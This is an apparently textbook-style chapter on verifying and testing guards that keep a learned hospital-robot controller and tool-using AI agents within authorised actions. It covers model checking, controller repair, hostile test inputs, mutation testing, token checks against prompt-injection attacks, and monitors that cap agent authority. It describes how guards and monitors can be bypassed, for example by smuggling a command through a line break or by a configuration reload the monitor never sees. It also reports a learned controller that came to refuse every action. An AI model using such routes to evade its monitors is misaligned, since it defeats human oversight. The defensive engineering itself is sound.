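A model checker can also calculate how likely an outcome is. Suppose a robot's attempt to dock with its charger succeeds with probability 0.9, leaves the robot where it was with probability 0.08, and damages the robot with probability 0.02. If the robot keeps trying until it docks or is damaged, the probability p that it eventually docks satisfies p = 0.9 + 0.08p, so p = 0.9/0.92, or about 0.978. The model checker solves equations like this one for all the states instead of running simulations.

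Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used this method on small networks whose weights a language model had written directly, without training. The largest environment had 16,496 states. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs without running out of fuel. All six networks written for this task succeeded with probability 1. Gross then checked a stricter requirement, that the taxi never carries a passenger when it has less than 4 units of fuel. Four of the networks met it with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0.

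A result like this applies only to the modelled task. When Gross extended the task to three jobs, two of the six networks completed all three with probability 0. The two-job model stops once the second job is done, so it doesn't cover what the networks would do next. The checker also replaces any unavailable action with the first available one in alphabetical order. The verified system is therefore the network plus this rule, and a taxi that ran the network without it might behave differently.

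### Repairing a controller that fails

A failed check may come with an example of what went wrong, but correcting the action it shows isn't always enough. If a car is already going too fast to stop, the mistake happened earlier. Retraining might remove the fault, but it can also introduce others elsewhere.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, describe a method called ReachECO that makes local repairs instead. It works on controllers that divide the range of possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. The method has five steps:

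1. Calculate a set of boxes that contains every state the system could reach at the next step.
2. If a box could lead to an unsafe state, look for a different action with a safe continuation.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for an earlier change that stays safe for one step longer.
4. Use a solver to choose a single action for each cell that satisfies all the repairs together.
5. Repeat the check from the earliest step that the repairs affect.

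The paper proves that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for the period checked, provided the model of the environment is sound. The procedure may stop without an answer.

In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never hit the car in front. When given the states that made a crash unavoidable, it took about 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the cells. Retraining the same kind of controller on its failures until it passed took 25 seconds and changed 97%. Without this information, ReachECO took 19 seconds and changed about 13%. Another retraining method, also without this information, never produced a controller that was safe in every test.

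A second task, with a simulated car, shows why testing isn't a substitute for proof. The original controller behaved safely in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough to make the controller provably safe. The tests may have missed a rare fault, or the verifier's boxes may have included states that the car could never reach. Kresse and colleagues can't tell which, but the repaired controller is safe either way. They used only tasks with few dimensions, and they consider larger systems the most important remaining challenge.

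### The next weight update

A proof about a network applies only to the weights the verifier examined. In the two-input example, suppose training changes the weight on relu(x1 + x2 − 1) from 1 to w. When both inputs are 1, the lead is then 1.2 − w.

| New weight w | Property | The same three pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to just under 1.075 | True | Still prove it |
| 1.075 to just under 1.2 | True | No longer prove it |
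| 1.2 or more | False | Cannot prove it |

The property may therefore still hold after small changes, but someone has to check that it does. Some verifiers, including NNV, can check a property for a range of weights instead of a single set, which helps only if later training keeps the weights within that range.

An update can also break a property while appearing to improve the network. One of Gross's taxi networks met the fuel requirement with probability 1, although it chose the best action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then edited the network's weights to correct the other choices. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. Another edit, guided by the model checker, restored it.

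ReachECO's repairs have the same limitation. Each repair adds a correction to the original controller's output in a particular cell, so it may be wrong once training changes that output. A hospital that trains its robot every night would also have to verify the new network every night, and keep using the previous one whenever the verifier ran out of time.

### When verification is worth the effort

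To state the property, an engineer has to say which goals are authorised for which inputs. If fixed code can work that out while the system runs, a guard can enforce it with a simple lookup, and the guarantee still holds after every update. A guard is therefore nearly always the better choice for a learner that chooses from a catalogue.

Verification makes more sense when the property compares several inputs. For example, a hospital might require that moving a person closer never makes the robot go faster. A guard that checks one situation at a time can't test this, because each speed may be acceptable by itself, but a verifier can compare two inputs at once. The 2026 competition included 50 problems of this general kind for the ACAS Xu networks, and four of the five tools that took part found counterexamples to all 50.

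Checking the trained network can also help when safety depends on many steps. Computing a shield requires working out which actions are safe for any learner. Verification only requires following the actions of one controller with fixed weights, so it may be feasible even when computing a shield isn't.

A guard protects the system only if its fallback is safe, and stopping halfway through a manoeuvre may not be. In that case, it is useful to verify that the network will never output an action the guard would block. An engineer can still keep the guard in case the verifier was wrong or somebody changes the weights.

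## Writing the tests that hold the guarantee in place

A proof of containment describes a guard on paper, but the robot runs a program, and programs change. Somebody can mistype a row of the authority table or add a shortcut around the guard without touching the proof. Tests that run after every change can catch such mistakes. For the hospital robot, the guard itself takes four lines of Python:

```python
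def guard(state, proposal):
    if type(proposal) is str and proposal in TABLE.get(state, ()):
        return proposal
    return "wait"
```

`TABLE` holds a set of goal names for each of the twelve states. If a state has no row, nothing is authorised there and the guard returns *wait*.

### All 60 pairs

The first test tries every goal in every state:

```python
from itertools import product

GOALS = ["wait", "ask", "recharge", "deliver", "disinfect"]
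STATES = list(product(["low", "medium", "high"],     # battery
                      ["normal", "maintenance"],     # mode
                      [True, False]))                # person in the room

def approved(state):       # typed in from the hospital's signed document
    battery, mode, person = state
    goals = {"wait", "ask", "recharge"}
    if mode == "normal":
        goals.add("deliver")
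        if not person:
            goals.add("disinfect")
    return goals

def test_all_pairs():
    assert sum(len(approved(s)) for s in STATES) == 45
    for state, proposal in product(STATES, GOALS):
        expected = proposal if proposal in approved(state) else "wait"
        assert guard(state, proposal) == expected
```

As in the proof, these 60 checks cover every policy because the guard receives only a state and a proposal. Checking all 244,140,625 deterministic policies in all twelve states would take about 2.9 billion calls to the guard, but these would only repeat the same 60. A test of one trained policy makes only twelve of those calls. If the policy is good, none of the twelve involves an unauthorised goal, so the test would pass even without the guard.

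The test checks more than containment. A guard that always returned *wait* would satisfy containment but fail 33 of the 60 checks, one for each authorised pair whose goal isn't *wait*.

The argument assumes that the guard has no memory. Suppose a programmer speeds it up by reusing the last answer whenever the proposed goal hasn't changed. The guard approves *disinfect* in an empty room, somebody walks in, the learner proposes *disinfect* again, and the guard repeats its approval. The test above would miss this because it changes the proposed goal on every call, so it never triggers the shortcut. Testing every pair of consecutive calls takes 60 × 60 = 3,600 runs and catches any fault that depends only on the previous call.

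The source of a test's expected answers also matters. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) gives an example from an air traffic control simulator in which aircraft fly a racetrack pattern around a fixed point. A fault that lowers their speed from 230 to 200 knots makes the pattern 24% too narrow. The test allows only a 6% error, but it still passes because it calculates the expected width by calling the simulator's own function at the same wrong speed.

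The robot's test would have this flaw if `approved` looked up the row in `TABLE`. Adding *disinfect* to the rows for occupied rooms would change both the guard's answer and the expected answer. The tester should therefore enter the rules a second time from the hospital's document, and preferably shouldn't be the person who wrote `TABLE`.

### A learner that misbehaves on purpose

A real learner may also produce something that isn't a goal at all. A hostile stub is a test replacement for the learner that proposes the worst or most malformed outputs the tester can think of:

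```python
from unittest.mock import ANY      # equal to everything

HOSTILE = ["patrol", "DISINFECT", "disinfect ", "", None, True, -1,
           float("nan"), float("inf"), b"deliver", ["disinfect"], ANY]

def test_malformed_proposals():
    for state, proposal in product(STATES, HOSTILE):
        result = guard(state, proposal)
        assert type(result) is str and result == "wait"

def test_unknown_battery():
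    for proposal in GOALS:
        assert guard(("unknown", "normal", False), proposal) == "wait"
```

The list includes variants of *disinfect* with capitals or a trailing space because later code might ignore such differences. `ANY` is a Python object that compares as equal to anything. If the guard had no type check and stored each row as a list, `ANY` would pass the membership check and the guard would return it. A test that only compared the result with "wait" would then pass, because `ANY` also equals "wait", so the test checks the result's type too.

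A guard that authorises effects must be tested with more malformed inputs than one that looks up names, because a description of an effect has more parts that can be missing. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a test suite that leaves out each of ten required fields in turn on each of 60 routes.

The learner may also deliver nothing, or deliver it too late:

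```python
def crashes(state):
    raise RuntimeError

def replies_late(state):
    clock.advance(1.0)             # the limit is 0.2 seconds
    return "deliver"

def test_missing_proposals():
    for learner in (crashes, replies_late):
        robot = Robot(learner, clock, time_limit=0.2)
        assert robot.step(("high", "normal", False)) == "wait"
```

The late learner proposes *deliver* in a state that authorises it, so only the time limit can make the robot return *wait*. The test simulates the clock because real delays vary from run to run. *The Threshold Problem*, an article about the Python testing library Hypothesis, describes how this variation can make a case that takes almost exactly the permitted time fail once and then pass when the library reruns it to show the error.

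Testers can't use a simulated clock to test a learner that never returns. They need one more stub, which loops forever, and the test passes only if the robot's step still finishes. The step won't finish if the learner and the guard share a thread.

A late reply can also be dangerous because the room may have changed before it arrives. Suppose the learner answers *disinfect* for an empty room, but somebody enters before the answer arrives one step later. The robot stays safe if the guard checks the answer against the current state, but not if it checks against an old state stored with the answer. A test can delay the reply by one step, change the room to occupied in between, and require the robot to *wait*.

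### What training and other routes might change

The proof assumes that training writes only to the learner. One test of this is to reward the learner for choosing *disinfect* everywhere and then compare the protected data with a copy made beforehand:

```python
def test_training_leaves_authority_alone():
    before = copy.deepcopy((CATALOGUE, TABLE))
    train(learner, reward=lambda state, goal: goal == "disinfect")
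    assert (CATALOGUE, TABLE) == before
    test_all_pairs()
```

Without `deepcopy`, `before` would refer to the same objects as `CATALOGUE` and `TABLE`, so the comparison would still succeed if training edited a row in place. The last line repeats the 60 checks in case training changed the guard's code but not the data.

A pass means only that this training run made no forbidden change. A more direct test tries to write to the table from the training code and passes only if the write raises an error. Even this test covers only the write methods the tester tried, so the operating system or the hardware has to provide the actual protection.

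Commands can also reach the motors without going through the guard. For example, a robot that loses power while disinfecting might save its current goal and resume it on restart, by which time a nurse has come in. To look for such routes, a tester can replace the guard with a function that always returns *ask*, while the learner always proposes *deliver*:

```python
ROUTES = [normal_step, restart, retry_failed_goal, remote_command]

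def test_every_route_uses_the_guard(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(robot, "guard", lambda state, proposal: "ask")
    for route in ROUTES:
        motors = RecordingMotors()
        route(motors, learner=lambda state: "deliver")
        assert motors.received == ["ask"]
```

Any other goal at the motors must have bypassed the guard.

This test depends on a complete list of routes. An engineer can instead draw the program as a graph, with an arrow wherever one part passes commands to another, and then delete the guard from the graph. Any path that still leads from the learner to the motors is a bypass. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* uses a similar check. The researchers made 24 faulty versions of their description of the system, five with an added bypass, and the check rejected all 24. But they point out that the check can't establish whether the description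 matches the installed system. A forgotten maintenance port would be missing from both the list and the graph.

### Inputs too numerous to list

The robot's speed limit can't have an exhaustive test of this kind, because distances and speeds are floating-point numbers. Suppose the hospital permits 0.3 metres per second when a person is within 2 metres and 1 metre per second otherwise. In property-based testing, the tester writes a statement that should hold for every input, and a library looks for an input that breaks it. Hypothesis does this in Python:

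```python
from hypothesis import example, given, strategies as st

@given(distance=st.floats(0, 20), speed=st.floats())
@example(distance=2.0, speed=1.0)
def test_speed(distance, speed):
    limit = 0.3 if distance <= 2 else 1.0
    assert 0 <= speed_guard(distance, speed) <= limit
```

The expressions that begin with `st.` are generators, which describe the values to try. Distances here run from 0 to 20 metres, and the proposed speeds come from `st.floats()`, which can produce any floating-point number, including infinity and NaN. Limiting the speeds to plausible values would be a mistake, because it would exclude the NaN that gets past a carelessly written check. *Domain and distribution*, a page of the Hypothesis documentation, recommends the most general generator for which the test should pass.

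When a test fails on an input, Hypothesis shrinks that input by trying simpler ones that might fail in the same way. In an example from its developers, a test asserts that x + y equals y + x for all floating-point numbers. The first failure was x = −10.0 with y = NaN, which Hypothesis reduced to x = 0.0 with y = NaN. The simpler input shows that NaN causes the failure and −10.0 is irrelevant. Hypothesis also saves the failing input and tries it first in the next run.

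Many mistakes occur at a boundary. If the programmer wrote `distance < 2` in the guard instead of `distance <= 2`, the robot would break the limit only when a person is exactly 2 metres away, and uniformly random distances would almost never include that value. Hypothesis tries the ends of each range more often, along with some constants from the source code. This makes it more likely to test 2.0 but doesn't guarantee it, so the `@example` line includes that value in every run.

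Containment seems well suited to property-based testing. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, measured how well such tests detect deliberately inserted faults. Tests for exceptions, types and membership of a collection were over 19 times more effective than other kinds, and containment is a statement about membership. Of the faults that the property-based tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs. That is a reason to run these tests often, but 20 inputs may not be enough, since the figure leaves out the faults that no test found.

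When authority depends on history, the test inputs are sequences of actions. In the software deployment example, the actions are *select*, *review* and *route*, and the guard must never let an agent route users to unreviewed software. If the guard fails to clear the record of a review when the agent selects a different version, the shortest sequence that exposes the fault is *review, select, route*. There are only 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 sequences of up to three actions, and 9,840 of up to eight, so a tester can run all of these and generate longer ones at random. The test should determine whether routing is allowed by checking the whole history for a review after the latest selection, not by reading the guard's own record.

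### How much a clean sample proves

Some tests can only sample. A tester might run the whole robot in a simulated hospital, for instance, and count how often it selects an unauthorised goal. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of N clean trials is (1 − p)^N. To find the largest failure rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean result, solve

> (1 − p)^N = 0.05.

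Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N. A tester who sees no failures in N trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N.

After 10,000 clean decisions, this bound is 3 in 10,000. A robot that makes 200 decisions a day could still fail about once every 17 days. To support a claim of less than one failure in ten years, or 730,000 decisions, the tester would need about 2.2 million clean decisions.

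The same arithmetic shows how easily a sample can miss a rare state. If a state comes up once in 10,000 decisions on average, the chance of missing it in 10,000 decisions is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Reducing this to 5% takes about 30,000 decisions. Putting the robot directly into the rare state, as the test of 60 pairs does, is much quicker.

The 3/N rule also requires the trials to resemble the decisions the robot will make on the ward, and inputs from Hypothesis don't. According to its documentation, Hypothesis is designed to find a failing input quickly, so it deliberately isn't designed to produce a uniform or realistic distribution. Ten thousand passing inputs from Hypothesis are good evidence that a guard has no obvious fault, but a tester can't use them to estimate a failure rate for the hospital. Estimating that rate requires a realistic simulation or a replay of recorded situations,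 and a new sample after each retraining if the result depends on the learner.

### Breaking the guard on purpose

A suite that passes might be unable to fail. Mutation testing checks for this by making a small change to the program, called a mutant, and running the suite again. If a test fails, it has killed the mutant. If everything still passes, the mutant has survived and the suite may have a gap. Here are five mutants of the robot's program, with "yes" where the test kills the mutant:

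| Mutant | Well-trained learner in all 12 states | All 60 pairs | Malformed proposals | Unknown battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return every proposal unchecked | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Change `and` to `or` | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Delete the type check | no | no | yes | no |
| Permit all five goals when a row is missing | no | no | no | yes |
| Add *disinfect* to the rows for normal mode with a person present | no | yes | no | no |

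The test with a well-trained learner kills none of them, because that learner never proposes anything the guard ought to refuse.

Tools can generate many such changes automatically. *Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python* (2026) describes Cosmic Ray, a mature tool that can delete statements, replace constants and alter a program's control flow. For access rules, *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) adds changes that turn a permission into a prohibition, turn a prohibition into a permission, or insert a new rule to test the default behaviour.

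The hospital's table has 60 entries, so reversing one at a time gives 60 mutants. The test of 60 pairs kills only 48 of them. In the other twelve, the table no longer authorises *wait* in some state, but the guard still returns *wait* there as its fallback, so its output does not change. Comparing each row of `TABLE` directly with `approved` would kill all 60. *Etna* (2026), a paper about a platform for evaluating property-based tests, avoids harmless mutants by selecting each mutant by hand to violate the specification.

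*Etna* also prefers mutation testing to measuring code coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. On the robot, two checks that propose *wait* and then "patrol" in a single state execute every line of the guard, but they would miss the last three mutants in the table.

Even suites written to test refusals can have large gaps. In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) tested one of his own programs, which checks the files that support a published claim and should reject any that don't match it. He deleted the program's 112 refusals one at a time, and for 75 of them no test failed. He had made a set of 16 altered bundles of files specifically to show that the program could refuse, but it detected only 10 of the deletions.

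Hill then compared two remedies. Fixing the four faults he had already found and adding tests for them raised the score from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119. The total grew because the fixes added some refusals, and detection didn't improve for any of the original 112. Writing a test for each refusal raised the score to 112 of 119. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the second remedy targeted exactly what the score measures. Hill also studied only one program, which he wrote himself. Still, the results suggest that an engineer should test each refusal before any faults appear.

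Canedo used mutants to measure how much self-referential expected values weaken tests. His property-based tests killed only 3 of 366 mutants that the existing tests had missed. When he based one test's expected value on published flight procedures instead of the simulator's own calculation, it killed 8 more of a set of 46. This evidence also comes from one author and one system, although he predicted the effect before measuring it.

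Mutation testing needs its own checks. Hill reports seven occasions when his measuring tools indicated success without measuring anything. For example, a mutant that crashes for an unrelated reason can look like a successful refusal. The unmodified program should therefore pass the whole suite and accept at least one valid input before anyone counts mutants.

A perfect mutation score doesn't show that the guard is correct either. *Teralizer* (2025) explains that mutation testing assumes real faults are small departures from a correct program, and that tests which detect simple faults also detect more complex ones. Just and colleagues, whom Hill cites, compared mutants with 357 real faults and found that 17% had no corresponding mutant. Someone sabotaging the guard is even less likely to make the kind of small mistake these tools imitate.

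### Comparing the program with a proved model

A large guard may be too complicated to prove correct in the language it's written in. Engineers can instead prove properties of a simpler model, then run the model and the production program on the same inputs, which is called differential testing. If their outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong.

Amazon Web Services used this method for Cedar, a language for writing access rules. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids certain requests. The program allows a request if at least one permitting policy applies and no forbidding policy does. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe a 1,673-line model in Lean and a 15,693-line production program in Rust. Among other properties, they proved that a forbidding policy always overrides any permitting policy, and that the program refuses any request that no policy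 permits and always finishes.

The engineers found 4 bugs while writing the proofs and 21 by testing:

| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proving properties of the model | 4 |
| Comparing the model with the production program | 10 |
| Property-based tests of the production program | 11 |

These numbers don't show that testing is five times as effective as proof, because the production program is about nine times as long as the model, and 8 of the 21 bugs were in reading and formatting policies, which the model doesn't cover. Property-based tests also found three bugs in the validator, which checks policies for errors in advance. The engineers hadn't yet finished the proof that would probably have revealed those bugs. Proof caught at least one bug that testing missed, which kept the validator from ever finishing on certain inputs.

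The model was sometimes wrong. In one disagreement, the production program accepted IP addresses written with octal numbers and the model didn't. In another, the model rejected a valid address. The two also measured text length differently, and the engineers eventually dropped that feature because it confused users. A proof about the model alone wouldn't have revealed these differences.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their random tests missed:

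| Reason | Bugs missed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests never produced the rare input that triggers the bug | 3 | The validator never finished |
| The tests didn't produce malformed inputs | 3 | A malformed policy crashed the program |
| The tests didn't call that part of the program | 3 | Filling in a policy template could cause a crash |

For the robot, the hostile stub addresses the malformed inputs, and the test of every route addresses the parts of the program that nobody called. Better generators can help with rare inputs. Cedar's engineers first generate a description of the data, then policies and requests that fit it. If they generated policies and requests independently, most policies would refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would exercise little except the error handling. Even with this method, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false".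 A new generator reduced this to 9.7%.

AWS still develops Cedar in this way. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a newer service that analyses policies, for instance to check whether two sets of rules permit the same requests. Proofs caught subtle bugs during its development, and AWS compares the production version with the Lean model every day. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* reports that AWS engineers also compared another access-control program with its replacement on 10^15 samples from production. Production samples reflect how people use a system, but they contain few of the strange inputs an attacker might try.

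The hospital could use the Lean function from the containment proof as its model. If the production guard is written in C, a tester can send all 60 pairs to both versions, which covers every valid proposal. For a larger guard, the proof covers every input to the model, but the comparison covers only the inputs the tester tried. LeanGuard avoids this gap by running the Lean code itself.

### When to run each test

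The guard's tests depend on the code and the table, so they should run on every commit (each time a programmer saves a change to the shared code). Retraining shouldn't affect their results, but the quick ones are still worth rerunning after it, because a failure would mean training has changed something it shouldn't be able to reach.

| Test | Every commit | Every retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 pairs, malformed proposals and unknown battery | yes | yes |
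| Crashes and late replies | yes | yes |
| Authority table and catalogue unchanged | yes, after a short training run | yes, after the real one |
| Every route uses the guard | yes | no |
| Property-based tests and saved failures | yes | no |
| Proof, and comparison with the model | yes | no |
| Mutants of the guard | yes, if the guard or its tests changed | no |
| Performance and number of refused proposals | no | yes |

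Rechecking a proof can be quick. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that checking all of Cedar's proofs and building its models took 185 seconds. Long random searches are better run overnight. In 2024, Cedar's engineers tested each property for six hours a day, and *Verifying Cedar Policy's correctness with property-based and differential response testing* (Käldström, 2026) reports nightly runs of about 12 hours. The engineers save a reduced set of the inputs from these runs and use it to test each code change. They release a new version only if the tests pass.

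The number of refused proposals doesn't affect containment, but it shows whether the new learner is still useful. If refusals rise from 2% to 40% after a retraining, the robot will spend much of its day waiting, and the hospital may prefer to keep the old network.

A vision network that decides whether the room is empty needs its own test after retraining, because all 60 pairs can pass even if the network fails to recognise a patient under a blanket. The hospital has to estimate the network's error rate from labelled images, so the 3/N rule applies. If the network correctly identifies all 3,000 images of occupied rooms in a representative test set, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the network misses fewer than about one occupied room in a thousand.

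## Keeping the running system the same as the one that was proved

The hospital's proof and tests apply to the robot as it was when somebody last checked it. The running robot can differ from that one in several ways:

- A command reaches the motors without passing through the guard.
- The room changes between the guard's check and the robot's action.
- Somebody, or an automatic update, alters the configuration.
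- The proved code relies on a false assumption about the ordinary code around it.

A false assumption can be there from the start, even if nobody changes anything after the proof.

### Bugs at the edge of proved code

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each has a machine-checked proof that its servers correctly follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in all three by reading the code and by disrupting the network and the disks during tests. They found 16:

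| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disks | 11 | A server crashed when a client's request arrived in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepted every program if the prover crashed |
| Protocols | 0 | |

The researchers spent more than eight months looking specifically for errors in the protocols. For comparison, they counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of reports on four widely used systems without proofs. Those systems are much larger and have far more users, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the proofs seem to have worked for the code they covered.

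Several of these bugs could also occur in a guard. Verdi's server used line breaks to separate commands, but it didn't check for line breaks inside a client's text, so one request could turn into two. The same could happen if the hospital robot's learner writes the question for *ask* and the guard sends each approved goal to the motor controller as a line of text. A question containing a line break followed by "disinfect" would give the controller two commands, only one of which the guard had checked. A search for routes around the guard would miss this because the extra command takes the approved route. Stating the length of each message at its start prevents the problem.

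Another of Verdi's bugs occurred when a server restarted and couldn't open its saved data. The server continued as if no saved data existed, so a temporary error, such as having too many files open, could make it lose track of past operations. If a guard that limits an agent to 10,000 requests had this bug, it would start counting from zero again after such an error. It should instead refuse every request until it can read its records.

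The proof-checking process needs tests too. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. The build tool stopped reading the prover's output before it reached the error message and reported success even for a program containing a false assertion. An engineer can catch this kind of fault by adding a deliberately false theorem to every build and requiring the checker to reject it.

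The specification bug was harder to see. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off its detection of duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover duplicates. Even so, anyone who relied on the proof for protection against duplicates would have been wrong.

Fonseca and colleagues then built tests for the connecting code, the specifications and the tools, which detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed the tests after finding those bugs, so the tests may do less well on new ones. But they show where to concentrate testing, because the code at these boundaries is usually only a few hundred lines.

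More recent software has had similar problems. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes a compression library with a proof in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any input under 1 GiB returns the original. In 105 million test runs, a fuzzer (a program that generates unusual inputs) found no memory faults in the library, but it did find a way to disable an unproved part of it and a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified compression program exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime, which wrote data beyond the memory set aside for it. A guard that runs as Lean code depends on the same runtime.

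### Between the check and the action

A correct guard can still approve an action that becomes unauthorised a moment later. Suppose the hospital robot takes 20 seconds to switch on its disinfecting lamp after the guard approves *disinfect*, and people enter an empty room at random, once every ten minutes on average. The probability that somebody enters during the delay is

> 1 − e^(−20/600) ≈ 0.033,

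or about one in 30. If the guard checks again a tenth of a second before the lamp comes on, the probability falls to about one in 6,000. To remove the gap altogether, the robot would have to lock the door before the final check. Disinfecting also takes time, so without a lock the robot must keep checking the room while the lamp is on.

For software agents, Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, describes a second check immediately before an action takes effect. When the first check approves an action, the program issues a token:

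> token = MAC(action, security facts, single-use number).

The message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that only a program with the secret key can compute. The security facts include who is acting, whose authority they have and which policy applies. Just before an action, the executor (the trusted component that carries out actions) looks up the current security facts and compares them with those in the token. It also checks that the permission is still valid and that the one-time number hasn't been used. If every check passes, it carries out the action and marks the number as used, both in a single step.

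An executor that rejects every command without a valid token also blocks many routes around the guard. A command from a forgotten maintenance port would have no token, so the executor would reject it. This protection fails if the port connects directly to the motors or the learner can get the key.

Shu tested the method on 10,302 actions that an agent proposed in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. The executor accepted all 10,302 when nothing had changed. Shu then repeated the test with ten classes of change, including a substituted action, a revoked permission, a different policy and a reused token. The executor rejected all 10,302 actions in each class.

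Those changes targeted the fields that the token covers, so the result mainly confirms that the code works as intended. In a more demanding test, a separate program generated changes without access to the executor's decisions. It produced 4,403 cases in which the action was no longer authorised and 5,899 in which it still was. Shu compared four versions of the final check:

| What the final check compares | Unauthorised actions carried out | Authorised actions carried out |
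|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is only the first check | 4,403 | 5,899 |
| The action only | 2,665 | 5,899 |
| The state and authority only | 1,719 | 5,899 |
| All of these | 0 | 5,899 |

The full method let through 25% of a broader set of 2,560 attacks that other researchers had written. Most of the attacks it let through involved facts that the token leaves out, such as where a piece of data came from, and a second check can catch changes only in the facts it compares.

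Including too many facts in the token can instead make the executor refuse valid actions. This happened with an earlier version of the token, which contained an internal identifier that another program sometimes regenerated without changing anyone's authority. It would also happen with the hospital robot if its token included the exact battery charge, because any slight drop in charge would invalidate the token.

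Shu also trained a model to decide which proposals should qualify in the first place. In all 12 training runs, it ended up refusing everything:

| System | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 80.6% | 1.6% |
| Fixed check at execution | 80.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned controller | 35.1% | 0% |

The learned controller still completed some tasks, presumably because they didn't require any action that it could block. Its perfect score against attacks is unimpressive, since a guard that always returns *wait* would score the same. The fixed check made no difference to the attacks in this test. It can stop an action whose authorisation has changed, but not one that an attacker has tricked the agent into proposing and that remains authorised.

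### A ceiling that updates cannot raise

The check at execution covers the seconds after an approval. But over months, an agent may gain tools, store new instructions or start a different kind of work. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a model of what should happen to the agent's authority when these changes happen.

When a user grants authority, the grant fixes three things:

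- a ceiling B, here a set of effects
- the agent's initial active authority, which lies within B
- a transition envelope, which lists the kinds of change that the grant survives

While the agent runs, its program can propose a different active authority. A monitor outside the agent's control clamps the proposal to the ceiling:

> active authority = proposed authority ∩ B.

For example, the hospital could use its 45 authorised pairs as B but withhold *disinfect* at first, so the robot starts with 42 pairs. If its program later proposes adding *disinfect* in all six normal-mode states, the proposal contains 48 pairs. The clamp removes the three for occupied rooms, leaving the robot with 45.

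The program may reduce the active authority at any time. Any other change must meet conditions that the grant sets in advance, such as a record of successful work. Only a new grant from the user can raise B, much as Qin and colleagues require the operator's signature.

The non-amplification theorem states that no series of changes to the agent can produce a protected effect outside the ceilings that the user has issued. For each action that the monitor admits,

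> actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ B.

The first step assumes that the monitor's description of each request is sound in Qin and colleagues' sense. The monitor checks the second step before admitting the action, and the clamp ensures the third. The theorem also makes the usual assumptions that the agent can't bypass or alter the monitor. Finally, it requires that any agent receiving delegated work gets no more authority than the agent that delegates it.

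The theorem still allows harmful combinations of permitted effects, such as reading a secret and then sending a message that reveals it.

### Changes that a grant survives

The transition envelope lists the permitted changes to the system, while the ceiling limits the agent's authority. If a change isn't on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if the agent's authority still lies within B. The hospital might list nightly retraining by an approved procedure, but not replacement with another manufacturer's network. Containment would hold for either network, but the hospital may still want to examine the new one before using it.

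Zhang and Zhang identify six overlapping classes of change that can make a grant out of date:

| Class | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, instruction or stored memory | Re-examine the agent, and continue only if the envelope lists the change |
| Capability | A new tool, password or network connection | Recalculate what the agent can do, then reduce its authority or ask for a new grant |
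| Delegation | The agent gives part of its work to another agent | Give the second agent only the authority for that part |
| Task or phase | Work moves from testing software to releasing it | Require a separate permission for the new phase |
| Trust context | The agent stores text from a web page as a lasting instruction | Record where the text came from, and review it before serious actions |
| Enforcement | Somebody changes the sandbox, the approval rules or the log | Stop, and accept the change only from outside the agent's control |

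The change of phase is easy to miss because every file in the agent may stay the same. An agent that has finished testing a program and is about to release it has the same model and tools as before, but its next action affects real users. A monitor that only compares software versions wouldn't detect the change.

Changes that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, an agent might install a software package and then edit a configuration file. Both kinds of change are on the list, but together they could open a network connection that the grant forbids. Zhang and Zhang regard this as the main unsolved problem in their model. They recommend that before each action the monitor estimate everything the agent could now do, and use the list only as a quick first check.

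That estimate is useful only if the monitor is informed of every relevant change. In one of the paper's constructed examples, a coding agent may edit source files and run tests but may not use the network. The program around the agent then reloads its configuration and gains a network service, without informing the monitor. When the agent runs its tests, the test program now sends the results to a remote server. The monitor receives only a request to run local tests, so it approves every time. There is no limit on how many forbidden transmissions can occur, even though all the theorem's other assumptions hold.

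A monitor that verifies the configuration only at startup would miss this reload. It is safer to route every reload through the monitor, which then stops approving actions until it has recorded the new configuration.

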